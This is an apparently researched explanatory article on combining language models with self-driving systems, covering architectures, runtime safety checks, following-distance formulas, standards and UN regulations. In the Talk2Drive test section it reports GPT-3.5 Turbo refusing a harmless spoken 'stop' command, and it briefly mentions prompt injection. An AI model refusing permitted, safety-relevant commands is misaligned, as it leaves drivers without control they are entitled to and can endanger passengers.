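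If a language model solved one of these problems, the overall average would hardly show it. In the example above, eliminating every serious crash near people directing traffic would raise the reported reduction from 90 to 92 percent, well within the margin of error. Engineers would have to count encounters with the situation instead of miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. The encounters would have to occur at many different closures, because 3,000 cars passing the same cones on the same night would mostly repeat one test.

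## Ways of combining a language model with a real-time driving system

A language model that can interpret cones and hand signals might prevent some of these rare failures, but its own mistakes could cause others. The harm from a late or wrong answer depends on how engineers connect the model to the rest of the car. Its output can guide a planner, help train a smaller model, control the car directly, or provide rules for other software to apply.

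### A slow adviser beside a fast planner

Waymo's cars interpret the road with two networks at once. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a fast network called the sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, along with vectors that describe the scene. A slower VLM works from the camera images. Both networks send their outputs to a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

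Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a planner that considers only free space would drive past. The VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

If the signal is late, the decoder can keep driving using the encoder's output, but the car gets closer to the fire in the meantime. Emergency reactions don't have to wait for the VLM. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov describes an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter".

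A wrong signal does harm only if the decoder acts on it. Waymo trains the three networks together, so the decoder learns how much to rely on the VLM from how much doing so helped in training. This should work well in common scenes, but the decoder will have less to learn from in rare ones, such as an officer overriding a red light.

Designers could also restrict an adviser to suggestions that make the car more cautious, such as slowing down or taking a detour. A false report of a fire would then delay the car by a few minutes. But this adviser couldn't help a car waiting at a red light while an officer waves it through, because the right advice there is to go.

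### A teacher that stays out of the car

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company uses them to train smaller ones. This is called distillation. A recording shows a small model only what one driver did in a scene, whereas a large model can give it a probability for every option. In the standard method, the small model (the student) learns by minimizing

loss = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

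where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's.

Suppose a recorded driver passed some cones on the left. The recording doesn't show whether passing on the right would also have been acceptable. The teacher model gives "left" a probability of 0.70, "right" 0.25 and "stop" 0.05. A student model that starts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the same actions has a cross-entropy loss of 0.83, which falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

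The car never queries the teacher while driving, so the teacher can't delay the car, but it also can't help the student handle new situations on the road.

Besides copying the teacher's mistakes, the student can fail to learn something the teacher knows. If officers directing traffic appear in one of every 10,000 training scenes, and the student's loss is 2 points too high in each of those scenes, its average loss rises by only 0.0002. Engineers therefore have to test such scenes separately or include more of them in training.

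NVIDIA also uses its larger Alpamayo models this way. The Chinese carmaker XPENG is distilling its newest driving model into a smaller version for older cars with less powerful chips. It plans to send this version to the first of those cars in December 2026, as ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营* (2026) reported.

A language model can also teach a driving system by adjusting its reward. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering network trained by trial and error in the CARLA simulator. GPT-5.2 read summaries of the network's drives and suggested changes to the reward, which people checked before retraining the network. The first change improved some measures of steering, but the car didn't get as far. The researchers corrected this in later rounds, and because the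 driving was simulated, the mistake put nobody at risk.

### One model that drives

A single VLA does both the reasoning and the planning, so there is no separate planner. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). The model goes from images to reasoning to a trajectory in one computation, and the stages mostly pass each other vectors that people can't read. If the computation finishes late, the car stays on its previous trajectory. Only a check outside the model can stop the car from acting on a mistake in the computation.

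XPENG also uses a single model but has removed the language step. XPENG (2025) announced that its VLA 2.0 goes from images to driving commands through "implicit tokens", which are internal codes instead of words. The company trained it on nearly 100 million unlabeled video clips. It reports that the model learned to recognize hand gestures without specific training, but gives no test results for this. NYU's *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), an abstract for a talk, describes the company's aim as bypassing "language bottlenecks".

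According to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, the model still combines linguistic data with visual and motion data, and XPENG has removed only the step in which a language model translated between seeing and acting. The company keeps a VLM for communicating with passengers and pedestrians. XPENG (2026) also described work on "deliberative reasoning" and on showing the steps behind a decision visually, which it considers critical for improving the software and earning users' trust.

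VLA 2.0 was in mass production by June 2026 as a driver-assistance system. XPENG reports that assisted driving made up more than half of the distance driven in the first month. It plans a trial driverless service by the end of the year.

XPENG's robotaxi carries two sets of computing hardware, each of which can take over from the other. This protects against a broken chip but not against a bad decision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which means that the hardware and software work as designed, from nominal safety, which means that the design leads to safe decisions. A functionally safe car can still crash if it isn't nominally safe. If both computers run the same network on the same images, they will probably both misread the officer.

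### A language model that writes rules

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) uses a language model to suggest rules and leaves the decision to a logic solver. Such combinations of neural networks and formal logic are called neuro-symbolic.

Perception software writes the scene as a list of facts, including each object's type, distance, speed and time to collision. The language model, Qwen3, reads the list and suggests three to six rules. Each rule must recommend one of nine actions, such as "yield" or "nudge left", and one of six speeds. A solver then combines the suggested rules with fixed safety rules. Emergencies outrank precautions, which outrank traffic law and efficiency. The same facts and rules always lead to the same decision.

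The language model takes about a second per frame, while the solver takes less than 5 milliseconds. In a car, the solver could therefore run in every planning cycle, using the latest rules from the language model. If the language model were late, the solver would have to use old rules, which might not cover a hazard that had just appeared. The fixed rules would still apply. Wei and AbdAlmageed computed all the decisions in advance for their experiments, so they haven't tested how well this works.

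A wrong rule does no harm if a higher-ranking one overrides it. But the ranking doesn't settle what to do when an officer waves a car through a red light, because the light and the officer both fall under traffic law. The solver also needs correct facts, so even with flawless logic it will give the wrong answer if the perception software lists the officer as a pedestrian.

The solver's decision also doesn't guarantee what the car will do. The planning network receives the decision as a vector and an adjustment to the starting speed, but still computes the path itself. In one example, the car is traveling at 6.9 meters per second when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 meters ahead. The solver correctly decides to yield with a target speed of zero, and the planner starts braking at about 2 meters per second squared. At that rate, the car needs 6.9² / (2 × 2) = 11.9 meters to stop. Stopping within 4.5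 meters would take 5.3 meters per second squared. The car might brake harder later, or the pedestrian might get across in time, but the solver's logic doesn't ensure either.

On recorded drives, the system's planned paths hit something in 0.075 percent of frames, compared with 0.09 percent for MomAD, the planner it builds on. The test set has about 6,000 frames (150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, at two frames a second), so the improvement is about one frame.

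Azarafza and colleagues avoid the delay by having a language model write the rules before the car drives. Anthropic's Claude wrote more than a thousand, and the researchers kept about 100 that the simulator could carry out. One slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it when cross traffic is hidden from view. People can read every rule in advance, which they couldn't do if a model wrote the rules on the road. A safety component uses the rules and can override the other components to stop the car. Because one rule stops the car at red lights, the car would ignore the officer at the intersection unless another rule made an exception.

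Both rule-writing systems are research prototypes. Wei and AbdAlmageed tested theirs on recordings, and Azarafza and colleagues tested theirs in simulation.

### A trusted fallback

With any of these designs, engineers can put a separate check between the planner and the controls. One established way is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers can prove safe serves as a backup. A decision module monitors both the machine and the complex controller's commands.

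If those commands might lead to danger, the module hands control to the simple controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can switch back once the machine is safe and stable again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex controller can propose anything, but it controls the machine only as long as the safety check allows.

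The module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 4 meters per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to start. With an obstacle *d* meters ahead, it can stop in time from any speed *v* that satisfies

0.2*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4) ≤ *d*

At 60 meters, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 21.1 meters per second. If the engineers can prove only that the brakes will deliver 3 meters per second squared, the limit drops to 18.4. The decision module would then intervene at speeds between 18.4 and 21.1 meters per second, even though the car could have stopped. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that a Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as the fallback's proven safe region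 allows.

Choosing a fallback is also harder for a car than for many other machines. Braking to a stop is usually safe behind a truck, but not on railroad tracks or in the middle of an intersection. Jäger and colleagues' system has several fallback controllers and determines, while running, which are safe in the current situation. They tested it with mobile robots, which face fewer hazards than a car in traffic.

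A check can also correct individual commands without handing over control, for instance by reducing the planned speed. This is called shielding. It interrupts the complex controller less than a handover does, but Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA resembles Simplex. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end system that does the main driving, alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". According to the technology site Tech Defused, a separate evaluator determines which of the two is active at any moment. A human driver must still supervise the CLA as another safeguard.

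A validation layer checks every trajectory that Waymo's driving model proposes. Waymo describes it as "a hard backstop" that tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws. The company also calls it "AI-based" and mentions techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check may recognize dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. But engineers can't easily prove how it will behave, and being able to prove this is the main reason to trust the simple controller in a Simplex system.

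The layer also may not be completely independent. Waymo calls it separate, but the world decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the plan and the check.

### Calculating a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that software can check exactly. The rules cover following other cars, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause. The aim is only that the car never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it.

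The rule for following another car assumes the worst case within stated limits. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as *b*_max. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*_min or harder. If the rear car's speed is *v*ᵣ and the front car's is *v*_f, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max)

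or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second. The rear car accelerates at no more than 2 meters per second squared and brakes at no less than 4, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the safe distance is

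6 + 0.04 + 30.4² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 65.3 m

With a response time of 1 second, it is

30 + 1 + 32² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 102.8 m

The extra 0.8 seconds adds 37 meters because the car travels farther before it reacts and may also be going faster when it starts to brake. The higher speed accounts for 12 of those meters.

Changing the assumptions can matter even more than changing the response time:

| Response time | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe distance |
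|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65.3 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102.8 m |
| 3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 204.8 m |
| 0.2 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 7.6 m |
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 121.6 m |

The third row shows why a car shouldn't rely on a slow language model for braking. If a separate system can brake within 0.2 seconds, the car can follow at 65 meters even though the language model needs 3 seconds to answer.

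When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. This is because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a proof-checking program to confirm the result for driving in a straight line.

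If the front car hits a parked truck, it can decelerate at much more than 8 meters per second squared, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers could cover this case by assuming that any car might stop instantly, but the car behind would then have to leave a gap of nearly 122 meters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding which risks a driver may reasonably ignore.

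### What these checks miss

A row of cones might close a freeway lane that is empty for the next 300 meters. A trajectory that passes between two cones into that lane would keep a safe distance from every other vehicle, stay on the pavement, and stay within the limits of the tires. It would satisfy RSS's following-distance rule, and a Simplex module that checks only for collisions would let the complex controller keep driving.

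*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks focus on collisions, the drivable area and whether a maneuver is feasible. Its framework also checks whether a command would take the car into a restricted area or prevent it from completing its trip. This could block the path into the closed lane, but only if the system already knows that the lane is closed. A map update can provide that information for planned roadworks. Otherwise, the car has to work out what the cones mean, which the planner failed to do.

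All of these checks depend on correct perception. If the sensors miss a stopped truck, the safe-distance formula will use the next vehicle they detected, and the result will be precise but useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and recommend at least two independent ways to detect any object.

Two systems can easily fail together, though. Suppose the planner's perception and the check's perception each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard one time in a million. If the check misses 10 percent of the hazards that the planner misses, both miss one hazard in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components are prone to shared faults. It recommends using different algorithms or sensors, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

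A check can also block the right action. One that strictly enforces red lights will stop a car even when an officer is directing it through and the planner has interpreted the signal correctly. But if the check makes an exception whenever the planner reports an officer, it no longer protects against a planner that detects an officer who isn't there. To avoid both errors, the check needs its own way of recognizing officers and their signals. That may be one reason Waymo uses AI in its validation layer, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in 2026.

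### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and decided against them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, published in August 2026, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale. He points out that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload a bad answer as a chatbot user can. Waymo also argues that when a system has separate parts, engineers can test each one on its own, for instance by checking whether the sensor fusion encoder found every pedestrian in a scene.

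Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios notes that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants would favor a company with its long head start. But Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless miles, and it had little commercial reason to keep a complicated system if a simple one worked as well.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, takes the opposite view in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He argues that dividing a system into perception, prediction and planning makes it easier to debug but limits how good it can get. Each stage passes on only what engineers thought to include, so the planner can't use anything the earlier stages left out. He also thinks many decisions are too subtle to write down. In one of his examples, a car has to choose between driving through a giant puddle and briefly using the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane is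 wrong when the driver can see it is empty for a long way.

Elluswamy does describe safeguards. Every Tesla has two computers, each with a copy of the networks. The computers check each other, and either can take over if the other fails. The model can also output detected vehicles, a 3D reconstruction or an explanation in words, so engineers can find out what it misinterpreted. He suggests that these "reasoning traces" help guarantee performance in rare situations. But when Manalu and colleagues changed the explanations in other models, it often had little effect on the path. If Tesla's traces are similar, his claim goes too far. In his talk, Elluswamy doesn't mention a separate rule-based check like Waymo's.

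The British company Wayve considers handwritten safety rules themselves a risk. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Shirouzu of Reuters in July 2026 that such logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Wayve's model instead learns to produce a "safety map" that identifies safe paths. This approach could work better than rules in unfamiliar situations, but if the same model plans the path and judges its safety, one error in interpreting the scene could affect both the plan and the judgment. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

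Waabi, a Canadian driverless-truck company, also trains its system end to end but rejects the "black box" label. Its *Redefining safety* says engineers can see exactly why the system made a decision. It also promises several layers of backup in hardware and software, and a "minimal-risk" maneuver if something fails. These measures may work well for a fault the truck can detect, such as a dead sensor, but the truck may not detect that it has confidently misread a road sign.

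NVIDIA also promotes end-to-end driving, but its classical safety stack puts it closer to Waymo on checks. The companies therefore disagree about whether one network should do all the driving and about whether a different kind of software should be able to overrule it. These questions are separate, and a company could consistently answer yes to both.

Waymo's driving model is already similar in design to Tesla's and Wayve's. Waymo trains it end to end, sending error signals back from the decoder through both networks that feed it. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that the system can still have separate modules. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would be much like Tesla's or Wayve's. It also found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and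 suspects that Waymo and its competitors exaggerate their differences, partly to impress investors.

The second difference, whether a separate system can block dangerous plans, is harder to dismiss. A car with such a system will behave differently from one that follows every plan, even if their networks have nearly the same structure. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that he wouldn't call either approach safer.

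### What would settle it

Crash rates without a human supervisor would be the most direct evidence. Elluswamy says that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving manually, based on more than 10 billion miles, but a person could take over for most of those miles, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. Tesla also runs cars with no supervisor on board in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and data from those miles would be more informative if Tesla published it in as much detail as Waymo does. Wayve's robotaxi service in London had a driver in each car when it started in September 2026, according to IoT Insider.

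Even a fair comparison of crash rates wouldn't isolate the effect of the design. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras, so a difference could come from the sensors or maps. A better experiment would change one part at a time on the same car. Waymo could run its system in closed-loop simulation with and without the VLM, and with and without the validation layer.

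It could also report how often the layer intervenes on the road. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the layer blocks 99 percent of them. One dangerous path then gets through every million miles, and without the layer, the planner would have to be 100 times as good to match that. If the layer blocks only half, a planner twice as good would be enough, so the case for the layer would be much weaker. Engineers would also have to count unnecessary interventions, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash behind it.

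Tesla and Wayve predict that unified models will cope better with new places. Elluswamy says Tesla first released its software in China without training it on any Chinese data. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how often each kind of system fails when it encounters closed lanes, officers and unfamiliar signs in a new city, before either has learned from driving there.

Waabi thinks simulation can supply much of the evidence of safety. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company says its virtual trucks now match real ones almost exactly, and that this demonstrates safety better than accumulating road miles. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a serious objection to relying on simulation. A simulator may correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the software and still be wrong about the next. If the new version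 occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, has called on the industry to publish its safety evidence, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*. Companies could make simulation results much more convincing by publishing predictions for each new software version before it drives, such as how often it will brake hard or enter a closed lane. Outsiders could then compare those predictions with what happens on the road.

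## Making a safety case for a language model in a car

Before a carmaker lets a language model influence a car, it has to combine its simulations, road tests and proofs into a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Three standards for road vehicles describe what the argument should cover, and two of them predate serious attempts to put language models in cars.

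### Where a language model strains the standards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a bug that makes the software skip a braking command. If a language model mistakes an officer's raised palm for a wave and answers "proceed", nothing has malfunctioned, because the chips work and the software is running as its engineers intended. ISO 26262 still applies to the computer that runs the model, but it doesn't help much with the wrong answer. The standard also assumes that engineers can divide software into small units and test each one against a written requirement, but a neural network has no separate unit for interpreting an officer's gestures.

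ISO 21448 covers harm that happens without any fault, because the system as designed isn't good enough for the situation. This includes the misread palm, and an answer that takes three seconds because the model wrote a long explanation. If a damaged chip caused the delay, ISO 26262 would apply instead. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger failures under ISO 21448, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. For a pedestrian detector, they can list darkness, glare and heavy rain. The list is much harder to write for a language model, since the input could be any sentence or street scene, and even the order of the answer choices can affect the answer.

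The third standard, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the other two to AI. It gives no detailed requirements, on the grounds that AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly. Instead, it offers principles for building a separate argument for each project, with guidance on training data, testing, and approving a model again after retraining. The guidance applies wherever engineers give the AI a safety requirement, whether the AI performs a function itself or guards another system.

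ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for "value alignment", which it defines as the system's behavior being "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and objects that the standard has only a few short sections on the subject. The definition is also hard to test, because human values and human intent can conflict. If a passenger says "stop here" while the car is on railroad tracks, the intent is clear, but obeying could kill the passenger. Engineers could write a more concrete requirement, such as braking within half a second of a stop command unless stopping is dangerous, but they would then have to define "dangerous".

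### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They come in two versions with a shared technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, which recognize one another's approvals, and binds them once they apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it. Both versions cover cars that do all the driving under set conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over.

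The UN Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30. The template almost certainly won't become law in the United States, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Manufacturers have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher bar than the human average in Waymo's comparison. Under the draft that Sidley describes, a manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system may drive, test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulator is credible. Auditors check how the company manages safety throughout the vehicle's life. Once the cars are in use, the company has to store safety data, investigate incidents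 and report them to the authorities. For a language model, that data would have to include everything engineers need to replay a decision.

The draft set no numerical limits and prescribed no technology, so it didn't rule out a language model. One clause required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer can guarantee that, so it has to show in its safety case that the remaining risk isn't "unreasonable".

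Approval authorities may struggle to judge such an argument. They lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI, according to a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The concept of a careful driver is also open to interpretation. The United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply it and be allowed to do so in different ways, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The UN forum may adopt guidance on such questions in March 2027. Until then, two authorities could easily reach different conclusions about the same language model, and under the UN Regulation the more lenient authority's approval could also count in the other's country.

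### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried to build part of a safety case for Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. A program called Whisper turns the driver's speech into text. A language model takes this text and a prompt written for the type of scene, and outputs a command such as "stop" or "change lanes to the left". The software then runs the command, which moves the vehicle.

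The researchers tested four general-purpose models by speaking 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They measured the delay and compared each model's choice with that of Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules:

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Same choice as keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
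| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 10 meters per second, a car travels 18 meters during GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay and more than a kilometer during Gemini's longest. Feakins and colleagues also report that some models returned an output in under 0.1 seconds. That figure probably excludes transcription time, which alone averaged more than a second.

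The last column doesn't measure correctness, because the keyword rules can be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models returned a lane change to the left. When the driver said "Stop here please", the rules and three of the models returned "stop", but GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and the models sometimes decline harmless ones too.

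Faulty transcripts caused another kind of failure. In Claude's run, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude chose a lane change to the left. In Gemini's run, "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" became "you". Gemini still correctly chose "stop", but the transcript can't have been the basis for that choice. A safety case shouldn't count that answer as a success, since the same guess could be wrong at the next intersection. The system should have asked the driver to repeat the command.

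Feakins and colleagues present these errors as evidence that such failures can happen, and they don't estimate how often. Thirty commands would be too few for such an estimate, because a model that made no mistakes in 30 independent trials could still fail nearly 10 percent of the time.

The test also covered voice control with general-purpose models, all now out of date. It didn't include a VLA that runs in the car and plans from camera images. Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models with a built-in chain of thought are entirely unsuitable for cars. Alpamayo 2 Edge can write out its reasoning, and NVIDIA gives its latency as at most 190 milliseconds. But their conclusion does hold for a car that has to wait for a model like Gemini 3 Flash before it can brake.

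### From the top claim to the gaps

Feakins and colleagues set out their safety argument as a diagram. A broad claim at the top splits into narrower ones, until evidence such as a test result can support each one. If a claim at the bottom lacks adequate evidence, the claims above it are unsupported too.

The top claim is about the feature the language model controls, within a particular vehicle design and a defined area of use. To support it, engineers would have to address every hazardous event the feature could cause. Feakins and colleagues work through one, delayed steering, and consider two causes. The model might not do what people want (value misalignment), or it might answer too late (latency).

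The value-alignment branch has three parts. First, the carmaker has to choose a suitable model, considering both its general behavior and its performance in this vehicle. Second, it has to evaluate the model and fine-tune it where necessary. Given the models' errors in the Talk2Drive results, this part is incomplete until a carmaker does substantial fine-tuning and shows that it worked. Third, the carmaker needs guardrails, including a monitor that catches unsafe commands. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear how this monitor would work, so the safety case has no evidence that it would catch those commands.

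The latency branch depends on the choice of model, the computer it runs on, and continued testing. This branch is also incomplete, because most of the measured delays were too long for safe steering. It is probably the easier of the two to complete, since engineers can set a deadline and measure whether a smaller onboard model meets it, whereas there is no agreed measure of value alignment.

Even with both branches complete, the argument would cover only delayed steering. It would need separate branches for GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal, which concerned stopping, and Claude's lane change, which nobody had asked for. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that other hazards remain, including hallucinations and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the model's input.

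### Vouching for somebody else's model

A carmaker might know what evidence it needs but be unable to get it. In the past, it could require a supplier to document every stage of a machine-learning model's development, from collecting the data to the final tests. The developers of a general-purpose language model train it on text from across the web, for no particular vehicle, and the carmaker has no say in how they do it. Feakins and colleagues call problems that arise in this training "upstream" and those that arise in a specific use "downstream". The refusal to stop was both, because it came from the model's general training but became dangerous only when somebody connected the model to a car.

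The carmaker can try to correct upstream problems itself. It can tell the model in the prompt to always obey a stop command, but this relies on the same model to follow the instruction, which Feakins and colleagues, repeating an earlier comparison, liken to "a fox guarding the henhouse". Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects. A simpler solution here is for engineers to send stop commands directly to conventional software, since the keyword rules recognized "stop" without a language model.

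The supplier may also change the model later. A carmaker needs to test about 30,000 varied stop commands without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 10,000. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, an update could invalidate that result. Installing a fixed copy in the car prevents this, but the carmaker still can't inspect the training data, and it has to test any improved version before switching to it.

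According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers how a model outside the car could affect the vehicle's safety, but not how anyone develops that model. The carmaker therefore has to account for the answers of a model whose supplier may have followed no automotive standard. A contract could help by requiring the supplier to give notice of changes, keep each version available for a guaranteed period, and share its own test results. Companies that train their own driving models have more control, although some also start from a general-purpose model, as Waymo did with Gemini.

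### How the evidence depends on the role

What a carmaker has to prove depends on what the model is allowed to do. It has the least to prove when the model only gives advice that the car can ignore. Engineers then have to show that the car is acceptably safe whatever the model outputs, including when it outputs nothing. They don't need to know how often the model misreads an officer's signals, because they can feed the planner false, late and missing advice and check that its trajectories stay safe. They also need to check the hardware, because a language model that shares a processor with the planner could slow the planner down even if its advice has no effect.

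If a language model's advice can change the car's plan, the safety case needs evidence about the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives advice once every 10 miles, and the carmaker will accept one dangerous plan caused by bad advice per million miles. The model gives 100,000 pieces of advice in that distance, so at most one in 100,000 may lead to a dangerous plan. If the car followed all the advice, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence.

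Suppose a validation layer blocks all but one in 1,000 dangerous plans. The adviser can then be dangerously wrong up to once in 100 times, which takes only about 300 trials to show. Testing the validation layer takes another 3,000 dangerous plans without a miss. If the adviser is wrong 1 percent of the time, engineers would have to collect 300,000 pieces of advice to find 3,000 real mistakes, so they would save no effort. They save effort only if they can write dangerous advice themselves or prove that the layer will block it. But invented mistakes may be easier to catch than the model's real ones.

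Limiting the kind of change the adviser can make also reduces what engineers have to prove. If the adviser can only slow the car down, they don't have to prove that it correctly recognizes an officer waving the car through a red light. They still have to show that it rarely brakes without reason and never brakes so hard that the car behind can't react. They should also measure how old the advice is when the car uses it, and set an age at which it expires.

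If the model is the sole driver, engineers need evidence covering the whole driving task: in all the conditions where it is allowed to drive, the model must detect what matters, plan safely and meet its deadline even in its slowest cycles. The main evidence has to come from closed-loop simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The model's written reasoning can support the safety case only if experiments show that the reasoning affects the planned path. Each new version also needs enough testing to show that the old evidence still applies. A validation layer reduces what engineers have to prove about the model, but only for dangers the layer can recognize.

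### When the car depends on the advice

An adviser can also become necessary without anyone giving it more authority. Suppose a car's conventional software handles 90 of 100 lane closures correctly, and an adviser raises that to 99. The company decides that 99 is good enough and starts sending its cars through roadworks. The planner can still ignore the adviser, but the safety case must now cover it, because without the adviser the car fails ten times as often.

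If the advice is missing in a random 5 of 100 closures, the failure rate rises from 1 to about 1.5 percent. The rate could be much higher if the model tends to be late in confusing scenes, which are often the ones the conventional software can't handle. If all five missing answers fall among the nine closures that only the model gets right, the failure rate rises to 6 percent.

Dependence can also develop during training, for instance in a car like Waymo's, whose planner learns to use the VLM's signals. To claim that such a car is safe without the VLM, engineers would have to test it with the VLM disconnected, and repeat the test whenever somebody removed an older component, such as a gesture detector, because the VLM seemed to make it unnecessary.

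Drivers can come to depend on advice too. Under the UN rules for driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, these systems assist the driver but never replace them, so the driver stays responsible. But a driver who has seen a language model give the right warning many times may stop looking for hazards. A carmaker that relies on drivers to catch the model's mistakes needs evidence that real drivers still catch them after months of use.

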